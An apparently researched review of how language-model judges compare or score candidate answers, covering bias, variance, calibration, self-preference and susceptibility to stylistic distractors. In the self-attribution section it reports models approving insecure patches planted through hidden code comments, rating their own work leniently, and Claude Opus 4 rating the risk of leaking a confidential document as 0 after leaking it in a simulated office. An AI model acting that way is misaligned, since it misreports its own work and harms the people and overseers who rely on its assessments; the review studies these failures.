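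On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the better of the other two methods achieved, and it matched that method's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On code, all three methods had about the same best accuracy. Comparison's advantage on programming problems can therefore become very small when the standalone judge is run more than once.

Varying the group size separates the effects of bias and variance. Standalone scoring had higher bias than joint scoring. Larger groups reduced variance faster, partly because each call rates more candidates, so the same money buys more ratings of each. On code, however, groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that comparing so many programs at once may be too hard, and they use groups of four by default.

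They also found that V1's practice of pairing candidates with similar scores makes its rankings noisier than random grouping does, probably because close pairs are harder to judge. On code, however, V1 had lower bias than SCORPIO. That may be why Singh and colleagues found careful pairing better than random pairing on the same benchmark, although they used 16 candidates rather than 128. Comparing close rivals may make the judge examine them more carefully but reach less consistent verdicts.

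### Why more judging stops helping

With 20 rounds of SCORPIO, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the task. Going from 10 rounds to 20 reduced variance by 19% to 28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the falling variance and estimated that bias would rise to 91% to 99% of the error as the number of rounds grew.

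That percentage is high partly because of how the terms are defined. With enough averaging, almost any judge ranks each pair the same way every time, so $p$ approaches 0 or 1 and nearly all the remaining error is bias, even if little error is left. The level at which the error stops falling is more informative. After judging its own solutions for 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of pairs in mathematics and 23% in code.

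SCORPIO's final accuracy was on average 14.3 points below what a perfect judge could have achieved by picking the best of the 128 candidates. A gap like this can occur even when the ranking error is low. If only one of 128 candidates is correct and the ranking error is 5%, about six wrong candidates score at least as high as the right one, and the program will probably submit one of them. Generating more candidates increases the chance that one is correct, but also adds wrong ones that might outscore it.

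The problem also affects large models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and compared summaries of the attempts in groups of four. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below what a perfect judge would achieve, while the variance kept falling.

Changing the judge helped more than further repetition. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, ranking error fell from 17% to 7% in mathematics and from 23% to 13% in code, and accuracy on code rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model, so this doesn't show that judging one's own work was the problem. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias on code as Qwen's self-evaluation, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on roughly half of those. A panel of judges could use such differences, though Buvanesh and colleagues didn't test one.

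Ranking mistakes can also build up when a system reuses its own solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues tested recursive self-aggregation, the merging method that Singh and colleagues also used, and found that increasing the pool from 8 to 128 solutions lowered accuracy on code by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first 128 responses tried to call tools that weren't available, and after repeated merging 40% did. When SCORPIO kept only the better half after each round, these responses almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

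### How much depends on reading the score

Some of the difference between formats comes from how a program reads the judge's score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two methods on pairs of responses that people had ranked. One takes the score with the highest probability, and the other takes the probability-weighted average that Kwok and colleagues later used. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of model, format and test.

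These are GPT-4o's results on RewardBench, a set of ranked pairs, when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Format | Most likely verdict | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Each response scored alone | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Asked which response is better | 89.7% | 90.5% |

Using averages for the standalone scores reduced comparison's lead from 5.7 points to 2.5, so more than half of the original lead came from discarding information in those scores.

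For smaller models, the order was often reversed. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with averaged standalone scores, but no more than 74.2% when choosing between two responses. Wang and colleagues think a judge has to be fairly strong to make use of a second response. That can't be a firm rule, since Singh and colleagues' small Qwen model gained from comparison on every benchmark they reported. The models Wang and colleagues used are also old and were judging other models' responses.

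Their method works less well when the judge reasons in writing first, because the model has usually settled on one answer by the time it scores, as the feedback model in Constitutional AI did. Written reasoning cut the average spread of GPT-4o's standalone scores on RewardBench from about 10% of the scale to 4%. In such cases, running the judge several times is a better way to measure its uncertainty.

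### A judge that looks accurate and chooses badly

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human or other trusted ratings. Landesberg shows that this check can mislead developers who want the judge to choose among several responses. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, a level many teams would accept. But picking the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. This method picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

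The correlation depends both on how well the judge separates prompts with good responses from prompts with poor ones and on how well it tells apart the four responses to the same prompt. A judge can get a respectable correlation from the first ability alone. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

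Ties made this worse. Two-thirds of the pairs had equal scores, and almost every prompt had at least two responses tied for the top score. Landesberg gives an example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the program picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

Direct comparison raised the gain from 21.1% to 61.2% of the maximum when there were only two responses to choose from. That test included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, so both figures are somewhat flattering. These are the figures for the four-response tests mentioned earlier, in which comparing every pair did worse:

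| Judge | Prompts | Each scored alone | Every pair compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-5's standalone result on this small sample is nearly four times its result in the main test, so the sample was evidently much easier or different in some other way. The sample isn't enough to show that comparison is worse for choosing among four responses.

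Breaking ties wasn't a complete solution either. In a 500-prompt pilot, Landesberg averaged five standalone scores for each response. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Such a small gain is what one would expect if bias were the larger problem.

### Winners that change and preferences that go in circles

A pairwise judge nearly always names a winner, but it may name a different one if asked again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measures this with 29 tasks, each with two good responses. Two OpenAI models compared each pair 50 times and also scored each response alone 50 times. The average standalone scores were almost equal. In the comparisons, the judges departed from their own most common verdict for a pair 13.6% of the time on average. This rate was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% in the worst case.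 It can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

These results aren't necessarily a contradiction, since changing verdicts are normal when two responses are almost equally good. The stable cases are harder to interpret. For half of the tasks, no more than about 5% of verdicts went against the majority, so the judge firmly preferred one response even though the standalone scores barely differed. It may have detected a real difference that the scores didn't reflect, since both responses averaged above 9 out of 10, or it may have had a consistent bias. The study has no correct answers that could show which explanation is right.

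On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability. Setting the models to give their most likely output made them more consistent, but some inconsistency remained. The models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both old and small by late 2026, and the pairs were deliberately close. The figures suggest caution about close calls, but they may not reflect how current judges perform.

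Pairwise verdicts can also be intransitive, with a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles among the responses of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% of prompts, however different the models were. Coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were only slightly more consistent than chance.

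Position bias caused some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues reduced it by running each pair in both orders, but some cycles remained. When they averaged over all the prompts, the judge's preferences among models had no cycles. Averaging therefore helps someone comparing models, but someone choosing one answer to one problem has no other prompts to average over. Candidate answers from the same model are also likely to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble with such pairs.

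Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter most when a program compares every candidate with one fixed opponent, because changing the opponent can change the ranking. Xu and colleagues found this when ranking 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses, from 95.0% to 96.4%. A designer who uses one reference answer to decide whether candidates are good enough faces a similar risk, and could reduce it by using several.

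### When a score means what it claims

Earlier work suggested that models judge an answer better when they can see alternatives. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models answer questions and then give the probability that a particular answer was true. In one version, the model saw only the answer it was judging. In the other, it first saw five of its own answers to the same question, listed as "brainstormed ideas". The second version falls between the two formats, because the model sees other answers but judges only one.

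Seeing the five answers clearly helped on arithmetic, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. It helped less with programs and written solutions to word problems. One likely reason is that short answers repeat more often. If "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among five answers, the model can treat the repetition as evidence for that answer, whereas two programs rarely match. The HMMT example above shows that a newer model can get more from long solutions, even when most of them are wrong.

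Kadavath and colleagues measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gives 50% scores 0.25. In the results they present in detail, combining the five answers with 20 worked examples of judging gave the best scores. Without examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

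Another of their experiments shows how a comparison can seem better calibrated than it is. Their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but one of the options was always correct, so the model only had to decide which looked best. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse, and the model rarely chose the new option when it should have. When a model compares its own outputs, all of them may be wrong. The models tested were from 2022, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the test is worth repeating on any judge that picks from a list.

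Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, got confidence scores by comparing different questions rather than rival answers to one question. They showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. They paired each question with several others at random, then turned the model's choices into scores with Bradley–Terry and two similar methods from competitive games. They used comparisons because direct confidence scores bunch together. In earlier work, GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions.

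They tested whether the scores could tell a user which answers to discard. Suppose a model answers four questions, ranked from most to least confident, and gets only the third wrong. Its accuracy is 100% on the top one, 100% on the top two, 67% on the top three and 75% on all four, which averages 85%. If the wrong answer had ranked last, the average would have been 94%. Across 14 sets of questions and five models, relative confidence raised this average by 3.5 percentage points over asking for a score directly, and by 1.7 points over a method that samples several answers and confidence scores. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose direct scores were already good, gained 1.1 points over those scores and nothing over sampling.

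Because the comparisons are between questions, all the scores share one scale, which ordinary pairwise judging can't provide, but that scale has no fixed zero. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the least confident answer gets 0 and the most confident gets 1. Even if a model answered every question correctly, one of its answers would get a 0. Their evaluation measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the improvement is in ranking answers by reliability rather than in calibration. To turn the scores into probabilities, a developer would need some questions with known answers.

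### Scores near 0.5 that don't mean "unsure"

A score can look like a probability without being one. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied Kwok and colleagues' method to 180 attempts at command-line tasks, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The scores came from a pairwise tournament, and the formula pushes them towards 0.5. The clustering is therefore not further evidence that standalone scores bunch together, and it doesn't show that the judge had almost no idea which attempts worked.

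In Kwok and colleagues' method, the judge rates two attempts in the same prompt from 1 to 20. The program rescales the ratings to 0–1 and uses them as the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. An attempt's final score is its average win probability across the opponents it meets. The rescaled ratings can differ by at most 1, so even ratings of 20 and 1 give the winner only 0.73 and the loser 0.27. A result of 0.55 corresponds to a lead of almost four points on the 20-point scale. The narrow range doesn't matter when the program only needs to pick the highest score, but a score of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance that an attempt is correct, or even a 55% chance that it is the better one.

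Probabilities that a judge states directly can also be wrong. Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better than another, and its answers were off by about 12 percentage points on average. The probabilities the model assigned to its own verdicts were off by 27 points. In a separate test of standalone scoring, only 74% of the judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the right score. The judge was overconfident in that test, so scoring outputs one at a time doesn't guarantee good calibration.

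Sun and colleagues propose replacing such scores with a verdict backed by checks. Their system judges each attempt alone. One model works out the requirements for success from the task description, without seeing the attempt. Other models run tests or inspect the files the agent left behind, and review the evidence. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". If the evidence is missing or a check fails to run, the system withholds full approval.

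On the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, this system succeeded on 30 and Kwok and colleagues' pairwise method on 24, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge in both. The scoring rule probably favoured the new system, since a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had worked, and five verdicts produce more ties than fine-grained scores do. The new system also took tens of minutes per attempt, while the pairwise method took seconds per comparison. Still, a standalone judge that could run checks did at least as well as a pairwise judge that could only read. In two tasks, though, the standalone judge marked a failed attempt as verified because it had checked the result against the agent's own output.

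## Leniency toward one's own work

A judge can be too generous to its own work in two ways. Self-preference is favouring its own output over another author's by more than the difference in quality justifies. Self-attribution bias is rating an output higher because the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Self-preference requires another author's output to compare against, but self-attribution bias can lead the judge to accept a bad draft even when it is the only one.

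Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give a formula that helps to work out what such biases do in each format. They treat a judge's score for an output as its true quality $Q$ plus a bias $b$. With those scores, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(\text{judge prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big((Q_A - Q_B) + (b_A - b_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns a gap between scores into a probability. Chen and colleagues study contests between two models, so they set $b$ to zero for the other model's output.

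If the judge wrote both outputs and adds the same bonus to each, the bonuses cancel when it compares them, so authorship alone can't favour either output. A standalone score keeps the whole bonus. Suppose two drafts deserve a 6 and a 7, and the judge adds 2 to anything it wrote. They score 8 and 9, which is still the correct order, but both reach a pass mark of 8 when neither should.

When a model compares two of its own drafts, its leniency cancels out only if it is equally lenient toward both, and it may not be. A model that has already given one draft to a user might defend it against a later one. It might also prefer whichever draft looks more familiar. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews earlier research that found judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own drafts can differ in predictability.

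### Early evidence of self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, had models judge summaries of news articles, both in pairs and one at a time. For the one-at-a-time test, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. They divided the rival summary's score by the sum of the two scores, so a result below 0.5 meant the judge had favoured its own summary. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, the result would be 2/5, or 0.4.

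GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries, and self-preference was stronger in models that recognised their own work better. Models may favour their own writing because they recognise it. But a model that writes better summaries than others would also prefer its own if it judged fairly.

To try to separate favouritism from real differences in quality, Chen and colleagues had three other models judge the same pairs. They measured bias as the judge's win rate for itself minus the win rate the outside judges gave it. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while the outside judges gave it 54.5%, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Without the outside judges, the 52.3% would have looked like mild favouritism.

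Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself 41.7 percentage points more wins than the outside judges did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. Style also seemed to affect the bias. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same "attractive" style, the bias of an 8B Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also look biased on this measure. Suppose a small model loses to a stronger one nine times in ten, but picks winners at random when it judges. It will give itself half of the wins instead of a tenth, which counts as 40 points of self-preference, even though it would give any other model half of the wins too.

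### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for this directly in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. Then they find a third model whose answer was also worse than the reference and ask the judge to compare that answer with the reference instead.

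Let $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference on question $x$, and let $p_{\text{other}}(x)$ be the probability that it votes for the third model's answer over the same reference. The excess is

$$\text{excess}(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{other}}(x).$$

Roytburg and colleagues average this over the questions. Suppose a judge has a 45% chance of choosing its own wrong answer over a correct one, and a 42% chance of choosing another model's wrong answer instead. Only the 3-point difference can be attributed to authorship. The 45% looks like strong self-preference on its own, but it is mostly because the question is hard for the judge.

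They reran the tests from four earlier papers with this control, using 16 models and 9 datasets that ranged from mathematics and code to translation and news summaries. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Test | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval (chat) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
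| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval (chat) | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval (chat) | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | CNN (news summaries) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model, which had looked biased in Chen and colleagues' test, was choosing almost at random. It had a 49.8% chance of choosing its own worse answer and a 50.0% chance of choosing someone else's. The 14B and 32B models chose their own worse answers far less often, but when they made mistakes, they favoured their own answers more. The control therefore reverses the earlier conclusion about size, at least for Qwen models on this test.

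Across 50 results, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The paper's abstract could be read to mean that this share remained, but the individual results and the conclusion indicate that it was removed. The average excludes the two news datasets and includes judges that preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, which count as reductions of more than 100%. In the same results, judges had an average 39% chance of choosing their own worse answer, and about 5 percentage points of that was excess.

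A large drop was likely, because the original figure counts every mistake a judge makes in its own favour. I put more weight on the excess remaining statistically significant in 28 of 54 results, including every result for translation and truthfulness. Self-preference is real for some judges, but much smaller than in the raw figures.

Part of the remaining excess could arise because a judge favors responses that share its answer, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only responses with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. The excess, averaged over mathematics, code and general knowledge, was still about 12 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. Some samples were very small, though. For example, Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the mathematics questions wrong.

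The GPT-4 result is striking because Panickssery and colleagues first reported self-preference on this kind of summary. GPT-4 had about a 67% chance of choosing another model's summary when it was worse than the reference, compared with 49% for its own. I doubt that GPT-4 was biased against its own writing. The other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and they may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the reference.

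Having the judge write out its reasoning first didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's excess from 9.4 points to 18.9 on mathematics but lowered it from 10.3 points to −4.8 on general knowledge.

When a model chooses among its own candidates, its uncertainty matters more than its self-preference because it wrote all of them. Hiding who wrote the candidates won't help a judge that finds the problem too hard. A more capable judge can help, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it took over judging Qwen3.5-4B's solutions in Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments.

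### A preference for model-written text in general

Żatuchin reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 from a different kind of data. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model-written descriptions, so the results form a five-by-five grid, with each model judging its own text along the diagonal.

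Let $y_{ij}$ be how often judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the human text. Żatuchin fitted

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ measures how favorably the judges as a group rate writer $i$'s text, and $b_j$ measures how favorably judge $j$ rates model-written text in general. The own-model premium, $\gamma$, applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains unexplained. In a full grid like this one, the best estimate of $\gamma$ is the average on the diagonal minus the average elsewhere.

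For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time and chose other models' text over it 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 points. Across all three datasets, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also tried all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers, and 17 gave a difference at least as large, so the result could easily be chance.

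The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a premium of 2 or 3 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Raw figures can mislead when a model chooses by position. In one cell of the grid, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than it chose other models', which looks like a bias against its own writing. But in 72% of those cases it chose the same slot whichever text was there, compared with 26% for other models' text. In the cases where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points.

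The preference for model-written text was far larger than any of these effects. Each judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Using another company's model as the judge may therefore do little to correct this shared preference.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six current models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. That preference could reflect leniency toward their own work, but a general preference for model-written text would produce the same result. To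 tell the two apart, one would also need to show each judge another model's work of the same quality.

A judge can also favor its own outputs when it grades them one at a time. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models grade responses against rubrics on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, and Gemma judges tended to overestimate other Gemma models too. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or for other Llama models. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

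An 11-point bonus could easily change a ranking of different companies' models. If Gemma-4B ranks several of its own responses, any part of the bonus that they share cancels out. But the bonus would still count in full if a developer checked each response's score against a pass mark.

### The same patch in two conversations

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges the same work differently when it appears as the model's own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and three ways of asking for a rating:

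- In a fresh context, a user's message contains the work and asks the model to rate it.
- In the previous-turn condition, the work appears as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn condition, the model writes the work and rates it in one reply.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs from SWE-bench and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Khullar and colleagues chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, so that many of the patches would be wrong. They used the projects' own tests to check which patches worked.

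They measured the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The ranking error in the previous section instead measures how often the order is wrong, counts a tie as a full mistake, and compares only solutions to the same problem.

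GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition, where it rated each patch right after writing it. This means it misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of good and bad patches in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 in the same-turn condition. GPT-5 could recognise most of the bad patches, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference.

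More generous ratings wouldn't by themselves lower AUROC. Suppose two passing patches get a 9 and a 7, and two failing ones get a 4 and a 2. All four pairs are in the right order, and they stay that way if every rating rises by a point. But if the passing patches get a 9 and an 8 and the failing ones get an 8 and a 4, one pair ties and AUROC drops to 3.5/4, or 0.875. GPT-5's ratings changed like this, rising more for failing patches than for passing ones. This may be partly because a good patch already rated 9 has little room to rise.

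When an AI compares two of its own drafts, its leniency cancels out only if it raises both scores equally. If it raises the worse draft's score more, the AI is more likely to choose the wrong one. For example, a draft that deserves an 8 might gain one point while a draft that deserves a 4 gains four, which shrinks the gap from four points to one.

The AUROC of 0.99 probably overstates how well GPT-5 would choose among several patches for one bug. AUROC pools patches for different bugs, so a judge can do well partly by rating patches for easy bugs higher. Landesberg found the same problem with correlations between a judge's scores and reference labels.

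Khullar and colleagues also ran a control in which they put GPT-5's patches into Claude Sonnet 4's conversation as if Claude had written them. Claude's ratings still had an AUROC of 0.99. At least in this test, the layout of the conversation wasn't enough to cause the problem; the judge had to be rating something it had actually written. A developer who tests a self-review prompt on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore see excellent results and still end up with a poor reviewer.

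Models also underestimated the risk of actions in computer-use scenarios that Khullar and colleagues had written in advance, so the bias doesn't always depend on real authorship. But when the models judged essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the conversation presented the essay as their own.

A model that judges its own work leniently could make serious mistakes. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in code to trick models into writing insecure patches, and kept the cases where the trick worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after leaking it. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting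 Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length had no consistent effect on its ratings of insecure code.

The remedy is to copy the output into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the model must reread everything instead of reusing computation from the original conversation. It also won't fix mistakes the model makes regardless of context. For example, the wrong HMMT solution that averaged 9.95 got its scores in fresh prompts.

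Singh et al. and Buvanesh et al. used fresh prompts for both standalone scoring and comparison, so avoiding self-attribution bias can't explain the gains they report from comparison. DeepSeekMath-V2's first generator graded each proof in the same response in which it wrote the proof, which was the worst condition for GPT-5.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues showed judges an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them that it was their own, told them that it was another model's, or didn't mention the author. For any given model, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Perceived risk dropped much more when the model had actually written the patch earlier in the conversation than when it was only told that it had.

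Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, attribute more of the bias to labels. To prevent models from recognising their own writing style, they had ten models plan stories by picking sentences from a shared list of 200, which described possible characters, settings, events and styles. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences. The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

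Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than other models'. Kimi K2.6 favoured itself most, by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings. Individual judges could still be biased despite that average. When Chae and colleagues refitted their statistical model with all ten judges, they found no significant average effect but large differences between judges. Żatuchin's review mentions a similar pattern in another test, where eight of 20 judges favoured their own work and nine favoured the other side.

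Next, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". The judge saw one selection at a time, and the label was sometimes false. These are the average ratings:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

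The label changed the rating by 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference. Six of the judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, than they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

This effect is similar in size to the one Khullar and colleagues found. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because real authorship in the conversation had a much larger effect. A second test by Chae and colleagues used research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. There, the label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale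 and lowered the ratings for feasibility.

A label effect of this size could still decide close contests. If a pairwise prompt labels one answer as the judge's own and the other as another model's, the judge might rate the first higher and the second lower than it otherwise would, and the two shifts would add up. Developers should leave such labels out when a model only has to choose the better answer, because they don't help it choose.

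### Crossing format with context

Almost all of Khullar and colleagues' ratings were standalone, so their results don't show whether comparison reduces self-attribution bias. They came closest to testing this in a side experiment with multiple-choice questions, where models rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. The models tended to raise their rating of the chosen option more than the others, which suggests that a model can still favor its choice after seeing the alternatives. But the effects were weaker and less consistent than in the main experiments, and the models hadn't written the options.

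A better experiment would have a model write two patches for each of many bugs, and keep the bugs for which exactly one patch works. The model would then judge the same patches in four conditions:

| | Fresh conversation | Conversation where the model wrote the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | Each patch rated alone | Each patch rated alone |
| Pairwise | Both patches compared, in both orders | Both patches compared, in both orders |

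Each format should get the same amount of computation, with repeated standalone ratings if necessary. The measure would be the share of bugs for which the working patch loses, with ties counted as half. If $E$ is that share, the protection that comparison offers is

$$\big(E_{\text{standalone, original}} - E_{\text{standalone, fresh}}\big) - \big(E_{\text{pairwise, original}} - E_{\text{pairwise, fresh}}\big).$$

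For example, if returning to the original conversation raises standalone errors from 10% to 18% and pairwise errors from 8% to 10%, comparison avoids 6 of the 8 added percentage points of error. The researchers should also record how many broken patches the standalone judge would accept, because a bonus given to both patches would show up only in that count.

A test for commitment would have the model submit the working patch to the user before judging in a third of cases, the broken patch in another third, and neither in the rest. If pairwise errors rise only after the model has submitted the broken patch, commitment to that patch is causing them. If they rise even when it has submitted neither, a likelier cause is that the model overrates its bad drafts more than its good ones. Repeating the test with another model's patches in the same positions would separate both effects from any effect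 of the conversation's layout.

If an agent can compare its drafts almost as accurately in the original conversation as in a fresh one, it could compare them in the original and avoid rereading them. It would still need a fresh conversation to decide whether the draft it chose is good enough to submit.

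## Which format is easier to mislead

A judge with no stake in an answer can still favour it for a bad reason. Researchers call a feature a distractor if it sways a judge but has nothing to do with the stated criterion. For example, a confident tone is a distractor when the judge is supposed to check formatting.

### Rewriting an answer without improving it

Tripathi and colleagues tested both formats by having a language model rewrite responses in three styles without changing the facts. One response was about a word problem on bus passengers. The right answer is 38, but the response gave 15. In the assertive version, it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. The prolix version, which uses longer words and denser sentences, reaches 15 after "meticulous examination". The sycophantic version opens by thanking the user for an interesting problem. The rewriting instructions forbade corrections,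 so all three versions keep the wrong answer.

The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models. In pairwise mode, they answered A, B or C, with C meaning a tie, and the researchers combined the probabilities of those letters across both orders of the responses. In standalone mode, they scored each response from 1 to 7, and the researchers weighted the possible scores by their probabilities. Both methods need access to a model's probabilities, which is one reason the study used open-weight models.

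One of the two datasets, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the other one, and asked again. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check. The tie rates mentioned earlier come from this dataset, where a tie was the right verdict.

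| Judge | Flips, standalone | Flips, pairwise | Ties, standalone | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
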